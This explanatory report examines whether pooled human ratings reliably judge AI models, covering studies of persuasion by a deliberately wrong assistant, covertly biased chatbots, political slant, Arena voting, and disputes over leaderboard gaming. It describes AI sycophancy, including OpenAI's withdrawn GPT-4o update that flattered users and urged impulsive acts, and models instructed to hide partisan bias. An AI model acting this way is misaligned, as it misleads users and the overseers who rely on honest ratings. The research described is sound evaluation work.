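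At the high end, the panel works well if the researcher chooses the cut-off carefully. Flagging debates with at least 55 reports catches 91% of the biased ones and wrongly flags 12% of the others, while a majority rule catches 98% but wrongly flags 35%. If the judges' errors had a correlation of just 0.05, a hundred judges would be worth about 17 independent ones, and their accuracy with the halfway cut-off would fall from 90% to about 70%.

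Even these figures may be too optimistic. With only 72 judges, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 37% to 60%, so a researcher wouldn't know where to set the cut-off. Neither the largest gap (p = 0.13) nor the gap for all four kinds combined (p = 0.31) is statistically significant, so the data are compatible with judges who can't detect the planted bias at all.

### Four wrong answers in a row

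*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot after it has misled them a few times. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability alone, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

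The assistant was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, so its errors came from those instructions rather than from training on human approval. Participants knew that the assistant might sometimes be wrong. Some saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

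| Participant's own answer to the fifth question | Correct answers shown | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | no | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | no | 38% | 48% |

Participants who received no feedback did not become significantly warier after four misleading conversations. When they were unsure, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded as many of them as one that had been right every time. Participants who saw the correct answers became warier, but the unreliable assistant still persuaded most of those who were unsure.

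Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in an assistant started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers had expected trust to grow as the assistant proved itself. Panelists who are experienced users of a chatbot therefore aren't necessarily better judges of it, because their experience may have taught them little if nobody told them when it was wrong.

However, people sometimes rated assistants differently even when they relied on them equally. In one experiment without feedback, participants rated how often their assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the assistant that was always right and 4.0 for the one that was always wrong. Pooled ratings could therefore separate the two systems, although no participant had seen an answer key. The signal was crude, because an assistant that was wrong half the time also averaged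 4.0.

The signal may also be hard to replicate. In the next experiment without feedback, ratings of incorrectness didn't differ significantly between the two assistants, but ratings of deceptiveness did. The earlier experiment had found the reverse. A researcher who wants to use such ratings would need to know in advance which question would show a difference.

### When pooled judgement recovers

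Feedback has the strongest evidence. Some participants began confident and correct, then faced an assistant that had already misled them four times. Among those who had seen the correct answers to the earlier questions, 79% rejected its fifth wrong answer, compared with 52% of those who hadn't. If these rates held for every question and people judged independently, a majority of 11 raters would be right 98% of the time with feedback and 55% without it. A researcher could therefore give raters feedback on solved cases before asking them about unsolved ones.

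Knowledge also helps, but only partly. Jones and colleagues combined first and final conversations from four experiments, including some with a newer model. They estimate that the assistant would win over 82% of people who began with 50% confidence in the right answer, and 60% of those who began with 90% confidence. A large panel of either group would tend to end up wrong. Selecting confident raters wouldn't be enough anyway, because the same participants had been about as confident in some of their wrong answers.

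Access to the source helps little if raters don't have time to read it. The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,750 English words. At 200 to 400 words per minute, which Liu and colleagues cite as the typical range for silent reading, that takes 9 to 19 minutes, but raters had three. The answer key for those questions came from three to five people with no time limit, so the test's designers did trust pooled judgement under better conditions. But those people weren't shown a model's argument for the wrong answer, and no experiment here tested whether the misled raters would correct their judgements if they had more time.

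In programming, raters could pool their tests instead of their verdicts. A single failed test shows that a program is wrong, no matter how many people have approved it. The answer key for the programming task worked this way, with an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people who had no time limit. One of the trained model's programs passed all four tests a rater had written, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the full set.

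## Measuring political slant through thousands of readers

Unlike a bug in a program, political slant can't be proven by a test. Two people can agree on every fact about the death penalty and still disagree about whether an answer treats both sides fairly. Researchers have therefore measured slant by asking very large numbers of readers to rate answers. Two large studies found that most AI models lean left when they answer questions about American politics, but the researchers asked their raters different questions and measured different properties.

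### Comparing answers from 24 models

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, or 18 per person. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, people compared anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 prominent political issues. This meant that raters' opinions of Elon Musk, for example, couldn't affect how they judged answers from Grok, his company's model.

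In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer describes the questions put to raters. They said which of two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias. The "both" and "neither" options made it possible to tell whether all the models leaned the same way, which can't be determined from a ranking alone.

In *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025), a model's score is the average of these evaluations, and a negative score means a slant toward the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. If "left" counts as −1, "right" as +1 and "no slant" as 0, o3 received 17 more "left" verdicts than "right" ones per 100 evaluations.

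*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer that raters placed on the left. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers. Raters perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's Grok models. Their scores for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

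These rankings apply to particular model versions. Hall reports that when the researchers repeated the exercise with models available by late summer 2025, raters placed Grok furthest left, and Gemini was the only major model they didn't score as noticeably left-leaning.

### How small a lean the ratings could reveal

There are 24 × 30 = 720 combinations of model and topic. An even split gives each combination about 250 judgements, or about 500 if every comparison counts as a judgement of both answers. Suppose that half of the verdicts on an answer are "no slant", which gives individual verdicts a standard deviation of about 0.7. The smallest lean that a conventional 5% significance test would detect 80% of the time is then

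2.8 × 0.7 / √n,

where n is the number of judgements.

| What the researcher scores | Judgements | Smallest detectable lean |
|---|---|---|
| One model on one topic | 250 | 0.12 |
| One model on one topic | 500 | 0.09 |
| One model on all 30 topics | 7,500 | 0.023 |
| One model on all 30 topics | 15,000 | 0.016 |

The study was therefore large enough to detect a lean of 0.17 on a single topic. Detecting a lean of 0.02 on one topic would take about 9,600 judgements. Fox Business reports that raters saw o3 as leaning left on 27 topics and neither way on three, and Gemini as leaning left on six, right on three and neither way on 21. On some of those 21 topics, Gemini may have had a slant too small for the study to detect. If the counts come from 5% significance tests, a model with no slant would still appear to lean on one or two of the 30 topics by chance. Gemini appeared to lean on nine, so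 it probably has some real leans in both directions, even though its average is nearly zero.

These calculations treat all judgements as independent, but a person who is quick to see a left slant may do so in all 18 of her judgements. If two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 180,126 judgements provide as much information about the overall lean as about 67,000 independent ones, which is still plenty. The number of topics limits precision more when estimating how a model treats politics in general. If a model's true lean varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 30 topics has a standard error of about 0.018 as an estimate for similar topics, however many people rate the answers. A score of −0.02 is therefore compatible with no general lean.

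### What agreement between the parties rules out

Republicans saw a stronger left slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies, according to Harrison, and in three of the five models in Hall's later results. This suggests that the ratings don't come only from the hostile media effect, in which people often think a neutral account is biased against their own side. If that effect were the only cause, Republicans would see neutral answers as left-leaning and Democrats would see the same answers as right-leaning.

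A simple model shows what this agreement establishes. Let s be the slant in an answer's content, b the pull of a rater's party, and c the effect of any cue that influences both parties equally. With negative numbers for left, the two parties' average scores are

Republicans: s + c − b

Democrats: s + c + b.

Suppose Republicans rate an answer −0.20 and Democrats rate it −0.08. The average is −0.14, and b, which is half the difference, is 0.06. Averaging removes the effect of party if it is equally strong on both sides, but it doesn't remove c, so the −0.14 could come from the answer's content, a shared cue, or both.

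Researchers can test a pooled rating by splitting raters into groups that should err in opposite directions, but this rules out only the errors on which the groups differ. For example, raters from both parties may have heard that AI models are "woke". If they knew they were reading AI answers, this expectation could shift every score to the left. It couldn't explain why o3 scored so much further left than Gemini, because raters didn't know which model had written which answer. To score the models differently, raters must be responding to a cue that varies between the models' answers, such as tone or vocabulary.

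When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, raters, especially Republicans, saw less slant in the new answers. These answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful", but Harrison describes one from a Google model that also had balanced content, with strong arguments for and against the death penalty. Raters could have been responding to the arguments, the cautious vocabulary or both. A researcher could test this by adding the cautious phrases to the Alibaba model's answer without adding any arguments for the death penalty. If its score moved toward zero, raters would be treating the phrases themselves as a sign of neutrality.

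Facts could also be a shared cue, because an accurate answer may look slanted to everybody if the evidence favors one party's position. The researchers reply that they chose contentious questions with no clear right answer, on which people may accept the same facts but weigh values differently. That works well for the death penalty but less well for tariffs and gun control, two of the other topics, because people disagree partly about what those policies do. Hall accepts that an answer people consider neutral may be factually wrong, and told Harrison that the team planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. He thought raters might see bias in the mere tone of "I'll just tell you facts".

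A cue such as tone can make an answer look left-wing to readers of both parties. This doesn't invalidate their ratings if a researcher claims only that the answer *looks* slanted. The cue becomes a shared artefact when someone uses the same ratings to claim that a model omits or misrepresents conservative arguments. Grimmer and his colleagues told Fox Business that they were assessing how users perceive the models, whatever the reasons for the slant. The Fox Business article's opening sentence goes further and reports that all major language models "portray a left-wing bias".

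Language models can't yet replace these raters in measuring perceived slant. OpenAI and Anthropic have published audits of political bias graded by their own models, but Hall reports that models' ratings often diverge from people's. This divergence doesn't show whether models or people judge an answer's content more accurately, since the human ratings can also be wrong about that.

### Approval from people on each side

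In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people who disagree about an issue whether they approve of an AI model's answer, rather than whether it favors Democrats or Republicans. They reasoned that a neutral party, such as a mediator in a conflict, needs to keep the trust of both sides.

The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values and wrote one question for each to separate the two sides, such as whether abortion should be legal. They took ten user questions per issue from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan. Each user question received eight answers. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT also wrote one answer for each side of the issue, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.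 This produced 1,600 answers in total.

Each of 7,434 participants gave their own position on four of the issues and read one answer on each without knowing which model had written it or what its instructions were. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The dataset, called PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings, seven for each of 29,736 readings. The seven ratings correlate strongly, so the amount of independent information is closer to the number of readings.

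On a scale from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 100 for "strongly agree", let s₁ be the average approval of an answer on one side of an issue and s₂ the average on the other. Stray and colleagues define the most neutral answer in two steps:

1. Keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other answer can beat with one side without doing worse with the other.
2. Of these, choose the answer with the smallest difference between s₁ and s₂.

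They call this the point of maximum equal approval. The next table shows the average approval of each type of answer across all 20 issues. The gap is conservative approval minus liberal approval, calculated before rounding.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 64 | 70 | −6 |
| Gemini, default | 62 | 69 | −7 |
| GPT, default | 60 | 72 | −12 |
| Grok, default | 60 | 61 | −1 |
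| Llama, default | 59 | 70 | −10 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 74 | 48 | 26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 47 | 75 | −28 |
| GPT, balanced | 68 | 69 | −1 |

Grok's default answers show why the first step is necessary. The two sides approved of them almost equally, but both rated the balanced answers about eight points higher. On the averages in the table, Grok therefore falls short of the frontier, and the balanced answer is at the point of maximum equal approval. When the researchers applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answer was the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues.

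The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama leaned liberal, in the sense that liberals approved of them more than conservatives did. Grok's didn't lean either way on average, but they did on particular issues. For example, liberals approved of them more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives approved of them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. For the balanced answers, the average difference in approval between liberals and conservatives was below 5 percentage points.

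With 29,736 readings spread over 1,600 answers, each answer had about 19 raters, or nine or ten on each side. If individual approval scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the gap for a single answer has a standard error of about 14 points, which is too large to tell whether that answer is slanted. For one type of answer on one issue, the standard error is about 4 points, so chance could have determined which answer ranked as most neutral in some of the closer cases. Over all 20 issues, the standard error falls to about 1 point, and GPT's gap of 12 is far too large to be due to chance.

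### One-sided answers as a measuring stick

Stray and colleagues instructed GPT to argue for one side in some answers, so their data include slant in a known direction. The pooled ratings clearly reflected this slant, with gaps of 26 points for conservative answers and −28 for liberal ones. These answers also help interpret the other gaps. GPT's default is about 40% of the way from its balanced answer to its one-sided liberal answer. Claude's default is about 20% of the way.

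The balanced answers serve as a baseline for testing whether conservatives approve less of GPT's default answers because they trust AI less than liberals do. If so, conservatives should also have rated the balanced answers lower, but the two sides rated those almost identically. When GPT switched from its default to a balanced answer, conservative approval rose by 8 points and liberal approval fell by 3.

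Subtracting one side's approval from the other's also cancels any cue that affects both sides equally. If a stiff tone lowers approval by five points on both sides, the gap stays the same. The study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instead averages the parties, which cancels the effect of party but keeps the effect of a shared cue. OpenAI's models leaned left by both measures, so a shared cue is less likely to account for the whole result, although the studies used different models about a year apart. A cue that liberals like and conservatives dislike, such as academic vocabulary, could still have produced a lean in both.

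Approval ratings also show how much a panel's results depend on its members. On average, people rated an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as a balanced one, within 2 points. An all-conservative panel's fairness ratings would therefore hardly distinguish a balanced answer from conservative advocacy, and its approval ratings would favor the advocacy. By the averages in the table, a one-sided conservative answer would get higher approval than the balanced one on any panel that was more than 78% conservative, and the same threshold applies to liberals and liberal answers.

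### Two properties with one name

Perceived slant and unequal approval will often occur together, but not always. An answer that refuses to discuss abortion favors neither party, so raters may well see no slant in it. Stray and colleagues use this case to criticize defining neutrality as the absence of slant, because people on both sides could dislike the refusal. By their definition, a refusal isn't neutral if another answer would please both sides more.

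An answer can also lose approval because it is balanced. On abortion, conservatives rated the balanced answer 26 points lower than the answer that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals rated the balanced answer 14 points lower than the one that took theirs. All the balanced answers had one paragraph for each side, so Stray and colleagues conclude that these raters objected to including the other side at all. Such ratings would mislead someone who wants to know whether an answer leaves out arguments.

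Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about slant toward a party, whereas Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on the issue in question. Many participants in the Stray study held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions. Opinions on the death penalty and labor unions, in particular, were only weakly related to the main division between liberals and conservatives. An answer about the death penalty can therefore be very unfair to its supporters and still not clearly favor either party.

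Raters may not separate an answer's bias from their own opinion of it. Stray and colleagues found that statements about approval, bias, fairness and inclusion of the rater's view gave similar results, and took this as evidence that they were measuring one stable attitude. This could be a problem for researchers who want to measure bias alone, because people who call an answer biased may mostly mean that they dislike it. The same problem could affect Hall's study. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers scored as unslanted, and interprets this as a preference for neutrality, but people may also be reluctant to call an answer slanted when they think it is good.

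Neither measure tests accuracy, because people on both sides might approve of a false statement or see no slant in it. This is mostly not a problem for the values questions in these studies, but a developer who trained a model to do well on either measure would need to check the model's facts separately.

### Whether people notice a planted bias

Raters in both studies knew they were supposed to evaluate an answer. In everyday use, nobody tells people to look for bias, and they may be thinking about something else. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, would notice a political bias that the researchers had planted in a chatbot.

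The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions told it to respond as a "radical left US Democrat" for 95 participants, a "radical right US Republican" for 93, and a neutral citizen for the other 111. The partisan instructions also specified which policies to support and forbade words such as "liberal" and "conservative" that would reveal the bias. Each participant discussed two unfamiliar political topics with the chatbot, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and asked its advice on dividing a city's budget. The researchers waited until afterward to ask whether the chatbot had been biased.

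Of the 188 people who had talked to a biased chatbot, 101 answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". Fisher and colleagues describe this as only about 54% and see a risk that users will mistake biased models for impartial ones. That concern is fair for individuals, but 54% is a hit rate, which is close to chance only if people also suspect a neutral chatbot about half the time.

The published tables suggest that they suspected it much less often. In all, 195 participants count as having judged the chatbot correctly and 104 as having judged it incorrectly. Subtracting those with a biased chatbot leaves 94 correct and 17 incorrect judgements in the control group. If "incorrect" there means calling the neutral chatbot biased, the false-alarm rate was 17/111, or about 15%. Sensitivity is then

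d′ = z(0.537) − z(0.153) ≈ 1.1,

several times the average of 0.24 for people judging human liars.

These rates would make a small panel useful. Suppose 11 people each have their own conversation with the same chatbot and judge it independently. If the researcher flags the chatbot when at least four of them call it biased, the panel catches 93% of biased chatbots and wrongly flags 7% of neutral ones. Requiring a majority would catch only 60%, because individuals are cautious about reporting bias. But the control group had 111 people, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 23%, and the best cut-off would change with it.

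The bias was also extreme. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version refused to take a position on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. Participants may have noticed that a chatbot was arguing for something, which the neutral version mostly declined to do. A milder lean, such as the one raters saw in o3, would probably be harder to notice in conversation.

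The control chatbot may not have been neutral, either. On topics that liberals tend to support, talking to it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, which the researchers hadn't expected. Some of the 17 apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

Participants who recognized the bias changed their opinions and budgets about as much as those who didn't, although Fisher and colleagues point out that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. A researcher could detect bias even if no participant suspected it, by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and comparing how much their opinions change.

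Democrats and Republicans noticed the planted bias equally often, at 54% each. But each party's figure averages people whose chatbot agreed with them and people whose chatbot didn't, and the two groups could differ widely. If 30% of people noticed a bias toward their own side and 78% noticed a bias against it, the average would also be 54%. Under the four-vote rule, 11 people who shared the chatbot's politics would then flag it only 43% of the time, while 11 of their opponents would almost always flag it.

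## Preference votes and the pull of length and formatting

In the studies of political slant, raters knew which property to look for. A far larger collection of human judgements comes from a website where users choose only which of two answers is better. AI companies advertise their place in the resulting ranking, but users may be voting for an answer because it is longer, sounds more confident, or agrees with them.

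Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched the site, now called Arena, as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt, and two models chosen by the site answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

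Because visitors write their own prompts, nearly every vote concerns a different pair of answers. The pooled votes can show which models people tend to prefer, but not whether any particular answer was good.

### How votes become scores

Arena pools the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models. Here each AI model gets a single score s for all its answers, on a wider scale:

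P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400)).

A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026).

Suppose model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 64 of 100. The best-fitting scores put A 100 points above B and 200 above C, which predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even though voters never compared the two. This is how Arena can rank hundreds of models without collecting many votes on every pair.

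Suppose that A and C are also compared directly, and A wins only 60 votes out of 100. No set of scores fits all three results, because a single score per model can't represent preferences that depend on the opponent. The best compromise places adjacent models 57 points apart and predicts that A beats B 58% of the time and C 66% of the time.

Scores are also purely relative, since adding 100 points to every model's score changes none of the predictions. The "both are bad" button is the only one that records an absolute judgement, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves those votes out of its analysis. People's standards could therefore rise without affecting the ranking. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that standards have risen, and that Arena is a good place to study this because many of its models are fixed versions that visitors have judged for many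 months.

On 18 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 422 models and 9,191,536 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,526 points, and the tenth-placed model had 1,498. By the formula, the leader would win about 54% of its contests against the tenth model, so most differences between the top ranks are small. Arena also publishes a range of plausible ranks for each model. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot ranked 24th after about 4,000 votes, but its range was 9th to 50th.

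Outside researchers can't easily check how independent the votes are. The public data that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* used don't identify voters, and one person may have voted many times. If a few enthusiasts with similar tastes cast a large share of the votes, the effective number of raters is much smaller than the number of votes.

### Adding length and formatting to the model

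In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's contests with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an explanation. It found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

LMSYS, the research organization that then ran the site, tried to separate style from content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

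P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Here β is a model's strength, on a scale where one unit equals about 174 Arena points. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. The γ coefficients measure how strongly the votes follow each difference. A computer program finds the β and γ values that together best fit the recorded votes.

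LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33. Finally, LMSYS puts the four features on a common scale.

The estimated coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an answer from an equally strong model wins 56% of the time. That advantage is equivalent to about 43 Arena points, compared with about five for a one-standard-deviation increase in lists.

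Correcting for style changed the ranking considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The top two models kept their places overall. With both corrections, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on a subset of hard prompts, though LMSYS writes that it rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first there.

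Length has by far the largest coefficient, yet formatting moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini more than length did, partly because the coefficients change with the set of features. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with many lists tend to be long, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length.

### When better answers are also longer

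Correctness is missing from the equation too, so length can get the credit for correctness in the same way. Suppose that model A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than model B's, and that A wins 56% of the time. Here are two possible explanations:

- A pads its answers with text that adds nothing, and voters like long answers.
- A writes out its reasoning, which takes more space and makes its answers right more often, and voters care only about correctness.

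If longer answers gain the same advantage in both cases, the votes look identical, and the equation gives a length coefficient of about 0.25 and equal strength for A and B either way. That result is right if A's extra length is padding, but if A is more often correct, the correction has removed a real advantage of 43 points.

LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the same example, in which explaining the reasoning makes an answer both longer and better. The analysis is observational, and LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting later. Until someone separates the effect of length from that of quality, it may be best to read the uncorrected score as counting the whole effect of length as merit and the corrected score as counting none of it. If the truth is a mixture, a model's proper score lies between the two. Arena publishes both versions of its text, vision, search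 and document rankings.

The choice between the two versions still matters. In an undated table from autumn 2026 without style control, Arena put a Xiaomi model 11th with 1,491 points. The November ranking put what appears to be the same model 31st, with 1,480. An 11-point gap means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, but it moved the model 20 places.

Some corrections for voter bias can also remove real differences in quality. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these voters favored the answer on the left, so Arena added a term for position. If the site assigns positions at random, position is unrelated to quality, and the correction removes only bias. The voters also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part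 of the chat, and Arena corrected for that as well. This second correction is more doubtful, because those models may be better at continuing the conversation.

The coefficients don't carry over from one task to another either. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently for search answers than for ordinary chat, and it returned to the uncorrected model as the default for search while it studied the difference.

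Style control also adjusts only for features that someone has added to the equation. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended it to the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They warn that this analysis is observational as well, and that positive answers may also tend to be good ones.

### Confidence and agreement

Controlled experiments can show more directly what raters reward, because the researchers know which answers contain mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used a language model to help write deliberately flawed answers, then had crowd workers and experts compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

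Raters can miss errors in confident answers even when they are looking for them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers with varying levels of assertiveness and asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people reported. The study also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

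People also like to hear that they are right, and researchers call replies that cater to this sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a well-written answer that repeated a user's mistake over a correct one.

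*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference for sycophancy in more recent experiments, in which participants discussed real personal conflicts with a chatbot. They rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, although it left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

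Agreement is harder to correct for than length. A program can measure an answer's length from the text alone, but it can detect agreement with the voter only if the voter has revealed an opinion. The four style terms also would not remove the advantage that flattery gives a short, plain answer.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

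Part of the cause was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' feedback can favor more agreeable replies, the same preference that Sharma and colleagues had found.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behavior:

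- Its standard test sets, including those for behavior, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off".

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

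The expert testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release checks didn't include a test for it. The users weren't wrong about what they liked, but the A/B test measured approval, which a model can earn by being too agreeable. If 55% of users prefer the more flattering of two versions, a test with 10,000 of them will almost certainly detect that preference, and a larger test will only measure it more precisely.

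The experts' vague complaint was useful because it didn't depend on whether they enjoyed the replies, but it would be hard to turn into a rule. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much weight the doubts deserved.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up and later regret the advice, but the rating records only the first reaction. OpenAI plans to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

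### The dispute over private testing

In the same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere, argued that large companies had an unfair advantage on Arena because they could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that Meta tested at least 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that ten nearly identical entries could raise a score by about 100 points.

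The operators, then called LMArena, reply in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100 points come from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between entries. They estimate that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

If scores vary around their average with a standard deviation σ, the best of ten will typically be 1.54σ above that average, and the best of 50 will be 2.25σ above it. A gain of 100 points from ten versions therefore requires a σ of 65. Two such versions would typically differ by about 73 points, enough for one to beat the other 60% of the time, so they could hardly be nearly identical. If the versions are equally good, their scores differ only by chance, and σ is the standard error of each score. In Arena's November 2026 table, models with about 3,000 votes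 have a margin of error of around 11 points, which implies a σ of about 5.6 and a gain of 13 points from 50 versions. For identical models, the operators' estimate is therefore much more realistic than a 100-point gain.

Eleven points isn't negligible, though. In the November ranking, it separates 15th place from 8th.

The operators' estimate also leaves open what happens when the versions really differ. LMArena argues that any substantial gain must then come from a better model, but "better" here means only that more voters prefer it. A company could test 27 versions that are equally accurate but differ in length, warmth and use of emojis, and learn which style voters like best. The advantage would persist in new votes because the voters' preference is real.

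This problem appears to have occurred with Llama 4. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a chatbot optimized for Arena. The version without that optimization, called Maverick, did significantly worse when Meta submitted it.

The critics also objected that OpenAI's and Google's models received 61.4% of the data from the site. More votes make a score more precise without raising it, but a company can use the prompts and votes to train its models for Arena. The critics tested such training and reported a gain of 112%. LMArena replies that the experiment used Arena-Hard, which has a fixed set of 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes. The experiment therefore shows that training on such data improves a model's scores from an automated judge, but not how much it would improve scores from human voters.

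The critics also entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena is right that this 15-point difference proves little, since the margins of error were around 20 points or more.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cohere's models compete on the site, and LMArena depends on the companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million and that it earns its revenue by selling evaluation services to AI companies and other businesses. It launched the first of these services in September 2025, a few months after the dispute.

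### What Arena has changed

Arena still lets companies test unreleased models. Since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Arena also began to remove votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, and later became more consistent in filtering out conversations that reveal a model's identity. These measures address lucky scores, careless voters and broken anonymity, but they don't stop a company from tuning a model to voters' tastes.

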